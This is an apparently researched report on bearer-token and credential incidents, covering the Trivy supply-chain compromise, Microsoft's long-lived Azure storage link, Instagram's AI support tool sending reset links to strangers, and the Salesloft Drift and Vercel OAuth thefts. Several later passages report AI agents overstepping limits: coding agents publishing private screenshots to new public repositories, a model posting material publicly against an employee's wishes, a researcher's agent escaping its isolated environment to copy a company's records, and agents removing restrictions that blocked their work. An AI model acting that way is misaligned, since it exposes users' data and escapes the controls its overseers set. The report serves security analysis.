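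It is uncertain whether Trivy's attacker took this route. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives a simpler account, that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and some old credentials remained valid. An attacker with one of those might not have needed to read any new secrets. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different precautions. Cancelling all the old credentials at once prevents the overlap, but one can still be missed without a complete list.

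### The malicious releases of 19 March

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used a compromised Aqua service account, aqua-bot, to start the release of a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The same account had pushed the defacement in February, according to the record Sharma found. The release became available at 18:22.

At the same time, the attacker altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two packages that let other projects add Trivy to their builds. Projects usually select a version of such a package by its tag, a movable label that points to a particular snapshot of the code. The attacker moved existing tags to malicious code, so builds that had used the same tag for months now ran malware. This was another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like the test script that was rewritten after its approval had been saved.

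The false versions of trivy-action stole secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The malware searched the runner's memory and more than 50 file locations for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled Aqua's. If that failed, it tried to upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Aqua notes that this fallback needed a user's personal access token, because the ordinary job token could not create the repository.

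Reports differ on how many tags the attacker moved in trivy-action. *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) repeats an early count of 75 out of 76 from Socket, a security company. Aqua's advisory gives 76 out of 77. Aqua's blog post gives 76 in its timeline but 75 in a technical passage marked as drawing on outside research. Aqua controls the repository and repeated its figure in the later advisory, so 76 of 77 is the better count. Both counts leave one tag untouched, which Aqua identifies as 0.35.0. The attacker also moved all seven tags in setup-trivy.

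Aqua gives two reasons why 0.35.0 survived. The advisory credits immutable releases, a GitHub feature that prevents changes to a published version, which Aqua had switched on for trivy-action on 4 March. The blog post also says that the tag already pointed to the code the attacker was using as the base for the false versions, so moving it would have been awkward and might have attracted attention. Immutable releases later complicated Aqua's repairs, because GitHub applied the feature to the altered tags too. After deleting those tags, Aqua could not reuse their names and had to publish the good versions under new ones.

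Aqua says it identified and contained the attack at about 20:38, but its own exposure times show that the clean-up took longer. The false Trivy release was available for about three hours, the false setup-trivy for about four, and altered tags in trivy-action for about twelve, until 05:40 the next morning.

The attacker returned on 22 March and used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software. The malicious versions stayed up for about ten hours. That evening, someone made internal Aqua repositories public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first attempt at containment.

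### Damage beyond Aqua

Every secret the malware copied from another company's build could enable another attack. Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP* (2026) traces attacks on five software ecosystems over five days in March to one stolen token. One affected package had 95 million downloads a month.

The later victims included Checkmarx's KICS, another security scanner, and LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) cites estimates that the campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* linked a leak involving more than 2,500 organisations to the LiteLLM breach and the poisoned scanner.

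That month, Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, a criminal group. According to Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, the group's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations. That total covers all of the group's attacks, not just the Trivy compromise, and may not measure the same thing as TechRadar's figure.

Trent attributes the February theft to TeamPCP as well. The evidence for the group's role in March is stronger, because the malware contained the group's name and resembled its earlier tools. Aqua considers the attribution plausible but warns that the name could have been planted to mislead investigators. Neither the name nor the resemblance shows who was running hackerbot-claw.

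### What Aqua and GitHub changed

Aqua removed the workflow that had exposed the token. After the March attack, it locked down the service accounts, tokens and automated jobs in its open-source projects, tightened permissions and began to move away from long-lived tokens. It also said it would enforce immutable releases and publish evidence of where each future release came from. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems.

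Aqua tells users to select code by its commit hash, a long identifier calculated from the contents, because nobody can point an existing hash at different code. This protection is incomplete if the selected code fetches other code by tag. Users who had selected an old enough version of trivy-action by its hash could still have received the malicious setup-trivy.

A week after the false releases, GitHub (2026) published plans to lock a workflow's direct and indirect dependencies by hash. It also planned to tie secrets to particular workflows or branches, so an unexpected workflow would not receive them. The secret restriction would block the nightly theft in the three-secret example if the bot's token could not alter the approved workflow or the rule. GitHub aimed to make both features generally available in about six months.

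Attackers were still using the same methods that autumn. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports that Socket found more than 500 accounts had taken part in the campaign since 7 October. That month, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) described a malicious software release that began with a key nobody had revoked.

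### Readable too early, cancelled too late

Unit 42's attack worked because, under version 4 of the artifact system, a job published its token before the token expired. Under the older system, the token expired first, so the published copy was harmless. If Aqua's suggestion is right, its secret rotation had a similar problem because the new secrets were in place before the attacker's access had ended.

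Shorter token lifetimes would have helped only in the Trivy case. GitHub job tokens already expired as early as they could without interrupting the work, so the remedy was to keep them out of the files. At Trivy, a token that expired with its job would have been useless during the rotation in March and, if the theft took place on 27 February, by the time of the defacement too.

A job token's expiry would not have stopped an attacker who acted immediately. At awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, hackerbot-claw got its code to run inside a job and sent the job's token to an outside server. In an earlier successful attempt, the step that ran the code lasted 5 minutes and 37 seconds. The token had permission to change the repository, so a few minutes would have been enough to add malicious code that remained after the token expired.

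## Links that carry access: a Microsoft storage link and Meta's password resets

File-sharing links and password-reset links are bearer tokens in the form of web addresses. Microsoft's AI researchers published a storage link that was set to expire in 2051 and gave access to far more than they meant to share. Meta's support system emailed Instagram password-reset links to strangers, who used them to take over accounts.

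### What a storage link contains

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, calls its version of these links a shared access signature, or SAS. Each link contains a file's address, a list of settings and a signature. According to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*, the settings and signature hold everything Azure needs to grant access, so the person opening the link doesn't have to send anything else.

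An example in Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* lets its holder read and edit one file for eight hours. These are its main parts:

| Part of the link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `sr=b` | The link covers a single file |
| `sp=rw` | The holder may read and write |
| `st=2023-05-24T01:13:55Z` | The link starts working at 01:13:55 on 24 May 2023 |
| `se=2023-05-24T09:13:55Z` | The link stops working at 09:13:55 the same day |
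| `sip=168.1.5.60-168.1.5.70` | Azure accepts requests only from these 11 internet addresses |
| `sig=...` | The signature |

The limit on internet addresses is optional, and without it the link works from anywhere.

To make the signature, a program joins the settings into one piece of text and combines it with a secret key, using a standard calculation called HMAC-SHA256. When someone opens the link, Azure repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signature in the link. If the holder changes the expiry year from 2023 to 2033, the two no longer match and Azure refuses the request. The holder can't produce a signature for the new date without the key.

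Anyone with the key can make as many links as they like. The cloud security company Wiz, which found the Microsoft researchers' link, explains in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* how users make an account SAS, the most popular kind of link. The user picks the settings on a web page, and their browser downloads the storage account's key and signs the link. Azure takes no part in the signing and keeps no record of the link.

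Entra ID, by contrast, signs each access token itself, so it can at least record that the token exists. An Azure administrator may have no way to tell how many links open a storage account marked as private. Logs can help, but an administrator has to switch them on for each storage account and pay more as traffic grows. They also don't show a link until someone opens it, so they can miss one sitting in an old email.

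An intruder who gets hold of an account key for one minute can sign a link that lasts for decades, and no log will record its creation. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers were already using such links as back doors.

### The link that was due to expire in 2051

The researchers put their code in a public GitHub repository, with instructions to download image-recognition models from an Azure link. They first published the link on 20 July 2020, and it was set to expire on 5 October 2021.

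The storage link expired on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone changed its expiry date to 6 October 2051. Because the signature covers the expiry date, this meant signing a new link. The timing suggests that the download had stopped working and that whoever fixed it didn't want to have to fix it again.

The link Wiz found opened the entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private data as well as the models. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

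The link also let its holder change and delete files. This was especially dangerous because the models were in a format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker could have replaced a model with a malicious version, and people following Microsoft's instructions would have run the attacker's code. Trivy's users ran malicious code in much the same way after an attacker moved the project's tags.

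Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. If the 2020 link was as broad as its replacement, the account had been open for almost three years. Without the renewal, access would have ended after 442 days. The renewal had extended it by 627 days when Microsoft cancelled the link, which would otherwise have stayed valid for another 28 years.

Microsoft (2023) said that the backups belonged to two former employees, that the link had exposed no customer data and that no other internal services were at risk. Since Wiz had found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, the last claim is true only if those passwords no longer worked or gave access to nothing important. Neither company reported that anyone had misused the link.

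Microsoft's scanner had found this link, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm. It has since fixed the fault and widened the checks that GitHub runs on public code to flag any Azure link that has excessive permissions or lasts too long. If the original expiry date had been kept, the link would have expired then even though the finding was dismissed.

Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes other overly permissive links at Microsoft that could have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows.

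### Cancelling one link without breaking the rest

Microsoft points out that an owner can revoke a storage link at any time by replacing the account key that signed it. But nobody can cancel a single account SAS on its own, because replacing the key disables every link signed with it.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example has sent storage links to 40 suppliers, all signed with the same account key. One supplier posts its link on a public forum. To cancel that link, the shop has to cut off all 40 suppliers. Azure has no list of the links, so unless the shop kept its own, it won't know who needs a new one until suppliers report that their links have stopped working.

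Cancelling the researchers' link probably interrupted their work too. Microsoft invalidated it on 24 June and posted a replacement on GitHub on 7 July, so the published download address presumably did not work for 13 days.

Azure has two kinds of link that are easier to cancel. One is a service SAS, which covers only one storage service and can refer to a stored access policy, a set of rules that Azure keeps on its own servers. Deleting the policy cancels only the links that refer to it. This would not have worked for the researchers' link because it was an account link, which does not support these policies.

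The other is a user delegation SAS. Its creator signs in through Entra ID and receives a temporary key for signing links. The key lasts at most seven days, and links signed with it stop working when it expires, even if their own expiry date is later.

| Kind of link | What signs it | Longest lifetime | How to cancel it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | The storage account's key | No limit | Replace the key, which ends every link it signed |
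| Service SAS with a stored access policy | The storage account's key | No limit | Delete the policy, which ends the links that refer to it |
| User delegation SAS | A temporary key tied to the creator's account | 7 days | Revoke the temporary key or remove the creator's permissions |

When someone opens a user delegation link, Azure also checks what the link's creator is currently allowed to do. The link can't allow more than its creator's own permissions, and it loses any permission that the creator loses. AWS uses a similar check to disable temporary credentials that it cannot revoke. On Azure, revocation takes effect with some delay because the storage servers keep copies of both the temporary keys and the creators' permissions. Microsoft warns of this delay but doesn't say how long it lasts.

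Microsoft now recommends avoiding links where possible and having programs sign in through Entra ID. It also advises customers to block access with account keys and to use a user delegation SAS when they need a link. In 2023 it advised limiting every storage link to an hour or less, to the smallest set of files and to the permissions the recipient needs.

User delegation links originally worked only for Azure's main file store. In January 2026, Microsoft made them generally available for three more storage services (ellievail, 2026, *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues*). The next month, it released a preview of a link that only one named person or program can use. The recipient has to sign in to Entra ID as well as present the link (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). Such a link is not a bearer token, so a thief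 who copies it from an email can't use it without also getting into the recipient's account.

The researchers wanted strangers to be able to download files for years, so none of this fits their purpose. With a seven-day link, their download instructions would have stopped working every week, and a link tied to one person would not have worked for anyone else. Wiz's advice to keep a separate storage account for external sharing suits them better. If that account had held only the public models and the link had been read-only, a 2051 expiry date would have done little harm.

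### Private material behind public links

Many services protect shared pages by giving them addresses that nobody could guess. This protection fails if someone puts the address where others can find it.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had appeared in Google search results. Users had chosen to share these conversations, which creates a snapshot at its own web address. Removing a page from search results doesn't disable its link, and when Fortune published its report, many of the exposed links still worked for anyone who had them.

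*Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them". This describes the technology fairly, but someone who sends a link to one colleague may not realise that the colleague can make it public. Fortune notes that a nearly identical problem had exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations.

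AI agents have also published private material themselves. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, including images of customer billing records, a payments console and unreleased features (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*). According to Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, the leak affected 343 companies.

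Developers had asked coding agents to change a program and show how it looked before and after. GitHub's command-line tool could add text to a pull request but couldn't attach a picture. A person could get round this by dragging the picture into a browser, which an agent working in a terminal couldn't do. The agents created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots and linked to them from the private pull requests. When Glow reproduced the behaviour in a lab, the agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it had to host the images elsewhere for reviewers to see them.

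The result looked to the developer like a normal pull request with pictures. Companies were unlikely to notice either, because 93% of the cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, which a check of the company's GitHub account would miss. Security scanners that search text for leaked passwords don't look inside images.

These links contained no secret and had no expiry date. The agents needed permission to create repositories, but blocking them from creating public ones would have prevented the leak. Limiting the permission to ten minutes would not have helped, because a public repository stays up after the permission ends.

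Anthropic reported similar behaviour during internal use in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group in 2026. An employee asked an early version to prepare technical material, and the model posted it on a public GitHub page against the employee's wishes. Early and final versions also occasionally showed confidential information to staff through services that create web pages outsiders can open. Anthropic's monitoring found this in fewer than one in 500,000 responses, with no sign of malicious intent. The company added filters to prevent it.

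That rate is low, but a busy agent can produce many responses. Glow's count shows that rare or ordinary-looking mistakes can add up to thousands of exposed images when many companies use similar tools.

### Instagram reset links sent to the wrong people

A password-reset link relies on the assumption that only an account's owner can read the owner's email. The website sends the link to the address it has on file, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. If the website sends the link to another address, the recipient can take over the account.

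Meta, which owns Instagram, introduced an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link. In the spring of 2026, the system sent links to addresses that did not belong to the accounts, when it should have refused those requests.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. On the day Meta discovered it, instructions were spreading on the messaging service Telegram. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force member with pro-Iranian images. The hackers also said they had taken short usernames worth more than half a million dollars in total.

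Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, but this is an upper bound. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted the 37 users affected there. Meta counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of those logins may have come from the real owners.

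The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that the same caution applies to the full total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gives the figure as "at least 20,225", but Meta meant it as a maximum. The number of misdirected links may still have been higher, because Meta's count leaves out accounts that two-factor authentication protected.

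Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. The reset link let an attacker replace the password but gave no access to the phone. Meta said attackers could log in only to accounts without this protection, and the hackers said their method had failed on accounts that used it. Krebs on Security wrote that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them.

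### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

Early press reports blamed the chatbot. Krebs on Security described a video in which an attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town. The attacker started a password reset, opened a chat with the AI assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to reset the password.

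Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, compared the chatbot to human support staff, who can also be talked into giving a stranger access. Meta instead said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug, a separate code path had not compared the new address with the one on the account.

These explanations lead to different repairs. If the chatbot was too easy to persuade, Meta would need to train it to resist, or stop it from starting password resets. Training alone would be a weak defence, because attackers can keep trying new wording and need only one success per account. If a check was missing, Meta can add ordinary code that compares the two addresses before sending a link. An attacker would then not receive the link even if the chatbot agreed to every request.

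The video supports Meta's explanation, because the attacker hardly had to persuade the chatbot of anything. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the request, in which the attacker simply asked the assistant to link a new address and promised to send it the code. The request worked because nothing behind the chatbot blocked it. Willison thought this barely counted as an attack on the model.

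Meta has an interest in describing its AI product as sound, though, and the design is open to criticism even if the product "functioned as intended." The company had connected a chatbot to a process that could hand over an account, with only one check between them. Willison advises against giving a support bot the power to take over an account in one step. In TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026), Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress argues that AI tools able to reset passwords need the same access controls as any other system with that power.

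Meta said it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The repair is the right one, but it makes the tool less useful. The assistant's intended tasks included relinking a lost email address, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. Someone who can no longer open their old email account needs the reset link sent to a new address, which is also what an attacker asks for. To help that person safely, Meta would need some other proof of identity beyond the chatbot's assessment of their story.

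### How much a shorter lifetime would have helped

A shorter lifetime would have limited the damage from Microsoft's link but not prevented all of it. If the link had lasted only an hour, as Microsoft now recommends, a thief would have needed a connection of about 84 gigabits a second to copy all 38 terabytes. At one gigabit a second, copying everything would have taken about three and a half days. But a thief who knew where to look could still have copied a file of passwords in seconds, and replacing a model with a malicious one might have taken only a little longer. Restricting the link to reading the public models would have prevented both, even with the 2051 expiry date.

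At Instagram, a shorter link lifetime would have made almost no difference, because the attacker had requested the link and was waiting to use it as soon as it arrived. A five-minute limit would mainly have inconvenienced owners whose email was slow. Making the link work only once would not have helped either, because the attacker was the first person to use it and the new password they set had no expiry date.

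Meta could cancel its links much more precisely than Microsoft could. On 31 May, it disabled the tool and invalidated every outstanding reset link that the faulty path had produced, without cancelling unrelated ones. This stopped attackers who had not yet opened their links, but not those who had already taken accounts. For the accounts already taken, Meta required everyone to prove their identity again before entering and told the affected users to reset their passwords. An attacker who took an account on 17 April could have been using it for more than six weeks by 31 May, unless the owner had noticed and recovered it.

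## Tokens held by connected apps: the Salesloft Drift theft

Meta could cancel its reset links because it had issued them. An app that connects to other companies' services holds tokens that those companies issued, often for many customers. In August 2025, thieves used tokens held by Drift, an AI chat product for company websites. The tokens let them copy data from Drift customers' accounts on Salesforce, where businesses keep their sales contacts and support requests. The copying went on for at least ten days before anyone cancelled the tokens.

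### What a connected app stores

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples adds a chat app to its website and wants every enquiry to go into its customer database, which another company runs. The shop's manager clicks "Connect" in the chat app. The browser opens the database company's own sign-in page, where the manager enters a password and a code from a phone. The page lists what the chat app would be allowed to do, and the manager clicks "Allow". The database company then gives the chat app an access token and a refresh token, and the app never receives the password.

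Agarwal of the security company Averlon explains that the app keeps both tokens on its own servers so that it can act for the user. The chat app will still write to the database after the manager logs out.

Each time it needs a new access token, the app sends the database company its refresh token and a secret that proves the app's identity. Suppose a thief copies the tokens and the secret from the app's servers at 09:30 on 8 August. The current access token expires at 10:00, so on its own it would give the thief 30 minutes of access. With the refresh token and the secret, the thief can get another access token at 10:00 and keep getting new ones. If the database company revokes the refresh token at 09:30 on 20 August and the access tokens stop working at the same time, the thief has had 12 days of access, using about 288 one-hour access tokens.

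### From a GitHub account to customers' data

Salesloft, the sales-software company that owns Drift, says on its *Trust Center* that the break-in began with its GitHub account. Between March and June 2025, the intruder downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

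CyberScoop, a security news site, pointed out that Salesloft had not explained by September how the intruder entered the GitHub account. According to a later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and copied code and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. The summary doesn't explain how the intruder got the tokens.

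Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, 139 days before the first known theft from a customer. Neither company has said when the thieves took the customers' tokens from Drift's servers. The thieves may therefore have had usable tokens well before they began to use them.

In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that the thieves had exported large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). On 9 August, they also used tokens from Drift Email, a feature that connects Drift to mailboxes, to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

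Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). Some victims probably kept quiet, and some of the 700 may have lost nothing. WorkOS, which sells login software, has since written that the thieves took data from more than 700 Salesforce environments, including Google's. WorkOS thus presents the potential victims as confirmed ones, and Google says it was never a Drift customer. WorkOS may have included Google because different hackers had broken into one of Google's Salesforce accounts that summer.

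### Why passwords and login codes did not stop it

Each customer's administrator had signed in to connect Drift, perhaps months earlier, and Salesforce issued the tokens based on that sign-in. The thieves used the tokens without going through a login page, so a strong password or a code sent to a phone could not stop them. Changing the password afterwards would not necessarily have helped, because a service can leave an app connected after a password change.

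The thieves used Drift's existing permission to read customer records, so they did not need to break into anything at Salesforce. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), argues that such attacks often go unnoticed because the attacker keeps to the access that the user already had.

Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, and the thieves' requests came from others. Google listed 20 addresses that the thieves had used, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted a customer's Drift token only from Drift's own addresses, it would have refused requests from all 20. The `sip` setting in an Azure storage link restricts access by address in the same way. An intruder who could send requests from inside Drift's AWS environment might still have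 gained access, but would have had to keep working from there while copying the data.

Google also advised customers to shorten their Salesforce session timeouts. A shorter timeout limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token alone. It would have done little here, because the thieves had also taken refresh tokens and could start a new session when the old one ended.

Rotating refresh tokens might have exposed the theft, but a thief who can still read the app's storage can copy each new token.

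### Searching support requests for keys

The thieves first counted the customers, possible sales, users and support cases in each victim's Salesforce account, then downloaded the records. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. The thieves later deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained, so victims could still see which queries the thieves had run.

Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves' main aim was to collect credentials. After copying the data, they searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. Support cases are a good place to find credentials because customers paste them in when they ask for help.

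Google told victims to search their records for the same things, including the letters AKIA, which begin the identifier of every long-term AWS key. Short lifetimes would have greatly limited these secondary thefts. AWS's temporary credentials last at most 36 hours, so one that a customer pasted into a support case in July would have been useless to someone who found it in August. A long-term key from the same case would have worked until its owner deleted it.

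Some victims had not stored secrets in this way. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the data stolen from the company as mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic case data.

### What the mass revocation stopped

In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft said it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce "out of an abundance of caution" and asked administrators to reconnect. Krebs on Security noted that the notice did not mention the token theft. Salesloft also assured customers in the notice that they were not affected if they did not connect Drift to Salesforce.

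That assurance was wrong, because the revocation on 20 August had ended only one kind of connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed the thefts through Drift Email and told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security reported that the thieves had taken tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

| How Drift connected | First known misuse | How the access ended |
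|---|---|---|
| To Salesforce, by OAuth | 8 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August |
| To Google Workspace email, by OAuth | 9 August | Google revoked the tokens by 28 August |
| To other services, by API key | None reported by Google or Salesloft | Each customer had to revoke its own key |

The thieves could therefore have used the Salesforce tokens for at least 12 days and the email tokens for up to 19. Elastic, a search-software company, found through its own checks that Drift Email had exposed one of its mailboxes. Nobody had notified the company, and its Salesforce account was unaffected.

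The revocation on 20 August made the stolen Salesforce tokens useless, and the thieves could otherwise have used them to take newer records. It is hard to show that this prevented any particular theft, because the last theft Google dated was two days earlier. Salesloft could not revoke API keys that other companies had issued directly to Drift's customers. It could only ask those customers to cancel the keys with each provider.

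Asking customers to reconnect before securing Drift's systems was risky. Customers who reconnected on 20 August gave Drift new tokens, but Mandiant dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline. If the intruder could still read Drift's stored tokens, the new ones would have been exposed too. Aqua suspected that its own credential rotation after the Trivy theft had the same weakness. There is no evidence that anyone stole data with the new tokens, and Salesloft said in August that it saw no continuing malicious activity.

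Salesloft later replaced the client keys that Drift used to identify itself to other services. It said this invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens, so the thieves could not use them to get back in.

### What it broke

Reconnecting Drift to Salesforce took an administrator a few clicks and about a minute's wait. The later shutdowns were much more disruptive. According to Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*, Salesforce blocked Drift on 28 August and then, the same day, every other Salesloft product. Salesloft said there was no sign of malicious activity in the other products.

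Sales teams could still make calls and send emails through Salesloft, but the software could not record them in Salesforce or import new contacts from it. Sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. When Salesforce restored the connection, Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile two sets of records that had changed separately. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September, and its chat windows disappeared from customers' websites. Many of its connections to other services were restored later.

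Most of this disruption came from uncertainty about how far the intruder had got. Cancelling the tokens for every service on 20 August would have caused less disruption and ended the intruder's access to the email accounts up to eight days sooner.

Revoking the tokens could not recover the copied records or cancel the keys inside them. Google publicly warned on 26 August, 18 days after the first theft, that the thieves were looking for credentials. Some victims may have heard privately before then. A thief who finds a working AWS key needs far less than 18 days to use it. The machines that took CyberDesserts' decoy keys mostly tried them within two minutes.

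### The Vercel breach

In 2026, an intruder used a token held by Context.ai, a much smaller AI company, to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other businesses. Context.ai had launched AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents made documents and presentations, and users could let them take actions in other apps.

Trend Micro traces the attack to Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company found an intruder in its AWS environment in March. The company hired investigators, informed one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the environment and the product. On 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, it announced that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too.

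Shutting down the servers did not cancel those tokens, because Google had issued them and would accept them from any computer, including a thief's. Neither Context.ai nor Vercel has said when the intruder first used the token that mattered, so it is unknown how long that token was usable.

That token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer and may not have known about the connection. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

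Vercel described the stolen variables as "non-sensitive", a setting that customers can choose, so they may still have contained secrets. Vercel advised replacing any API keys, database passwords and tokens stored that way. Arcade, which sells software for managing AI agents' permissions, reports that someone offered the stolen data for sale at $2 million.

By then, cancelling the employee's Context.ai token would not have been enough, because the attacker had used it to reach other credentials, each with its own issuer and lifetime. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not disable the stolen secrets. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after disclosing it.

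Context.ai says Vercel's Google settings allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but its point is fair because a company can require an administrator to approve new apps. The problem is likely to grow as people connect personal AI agents to their work accounts. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), an article with a promotional tone, notes that where a company lets staff approve apps themselves, an employee only has to click "Allow".

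### Agents that look for application secrets

Attackers can also steal the secret that an app uses to identify itself. In some systems, including Microsoft's Entra ID, an app can use this secret to get access tokens with no user involved. Revoking users' refresh tokens then doesn't stop the thief, so the owner has to replace the secret or disable the app.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for these secrets. Agents then signed in as the apps and took further actions inside the organisations that used them. Microsoft found successful sign-ins to dozens of apps across several organisations, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026). The activity began in August.

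In at least one case, an agent went from scanning GitHub to copying data out of Azure Key Vault in five minutes. An Entra ID access token normally lasts 60 to 90 minutes, so the agent could have finished long before its first token expired, and a 15-minute lifetime would not have stopped it. The thief may also have taken credentials from the vault that outlast the app's own secret.

### Exposed secrets at other companies

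Several companies that store secrets for their customers reported break-ins around the same time. Most of their disclosures show that an intruder could read the secrets but include no record of anyone using them.

At Railway, another hosting company, an intruder decrypted customers' variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. According to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, the first exploit occurred at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, and Railway's engineers noticed at 13:58, six and a half hours later. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies' software, disclosed on 1 November that an attacker had gained access to some organisations' environment variables. Allam's short notice, *Security Disclosure* (2026), does not report that anyone used them.

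Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, said that an attack by AI agents had exposed "live tokens" for all its users. The company took its login page and several products offline. To restore some of them, it asked customers for a list of trusted internet addresses so that it could limit access to those addresses. The same restriction would have blocked the known thieves in the Drift case.

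The WorkOS incident was of a different kind. The company provides login systems for other businesses, so a theft of its customers' tokens could have been serious. Its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), discussed the break-in as part of a rise in attacks by AI agents. Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the source as a security researcher's agent, which had escaped from its isolated environment while running a test with ARTEX.

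The agent got into an internal sales tool with a predictable credential that WorkOS had meant only for software development. It first got in on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, after the agent had finished copying records in bulk. The records included excerpts from support conversations, the kind of material the Drift thieves had searched for keys. WorkOS did not report any keys in them, and it found no effect beyond its sales and support data. The researcher said they had deleted the data. Neither notice shows that anyone used a customer's token.

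Northflank, which hosts software and databases, told customers on 30 October to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. It then added that users had reported unauthorised use of AI API keys stored on Northflank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Northflank had not said how many customers this affected.

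Northflank's engineers looked at the first alert within a minute and changed the network rules 19 minutes after it arrived. But the stolen keys gave access to accounts at AI companies, which Northflank does not control, and each key kept working until the customer asked the company that had issued it to revoke it.

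## Agents that change access rules during a task

The intruders at Salesloft and Northflank used access that customers had already granted. An AI agent can also create new access during a task, even without an intruder. At Meta in March 2026, an employee followed an agent's advice and exposed sensitive data to colleagues who weren't authorized to see it. In other cases, agents were able to edit a restriction that was blocking their work, and they removed it.

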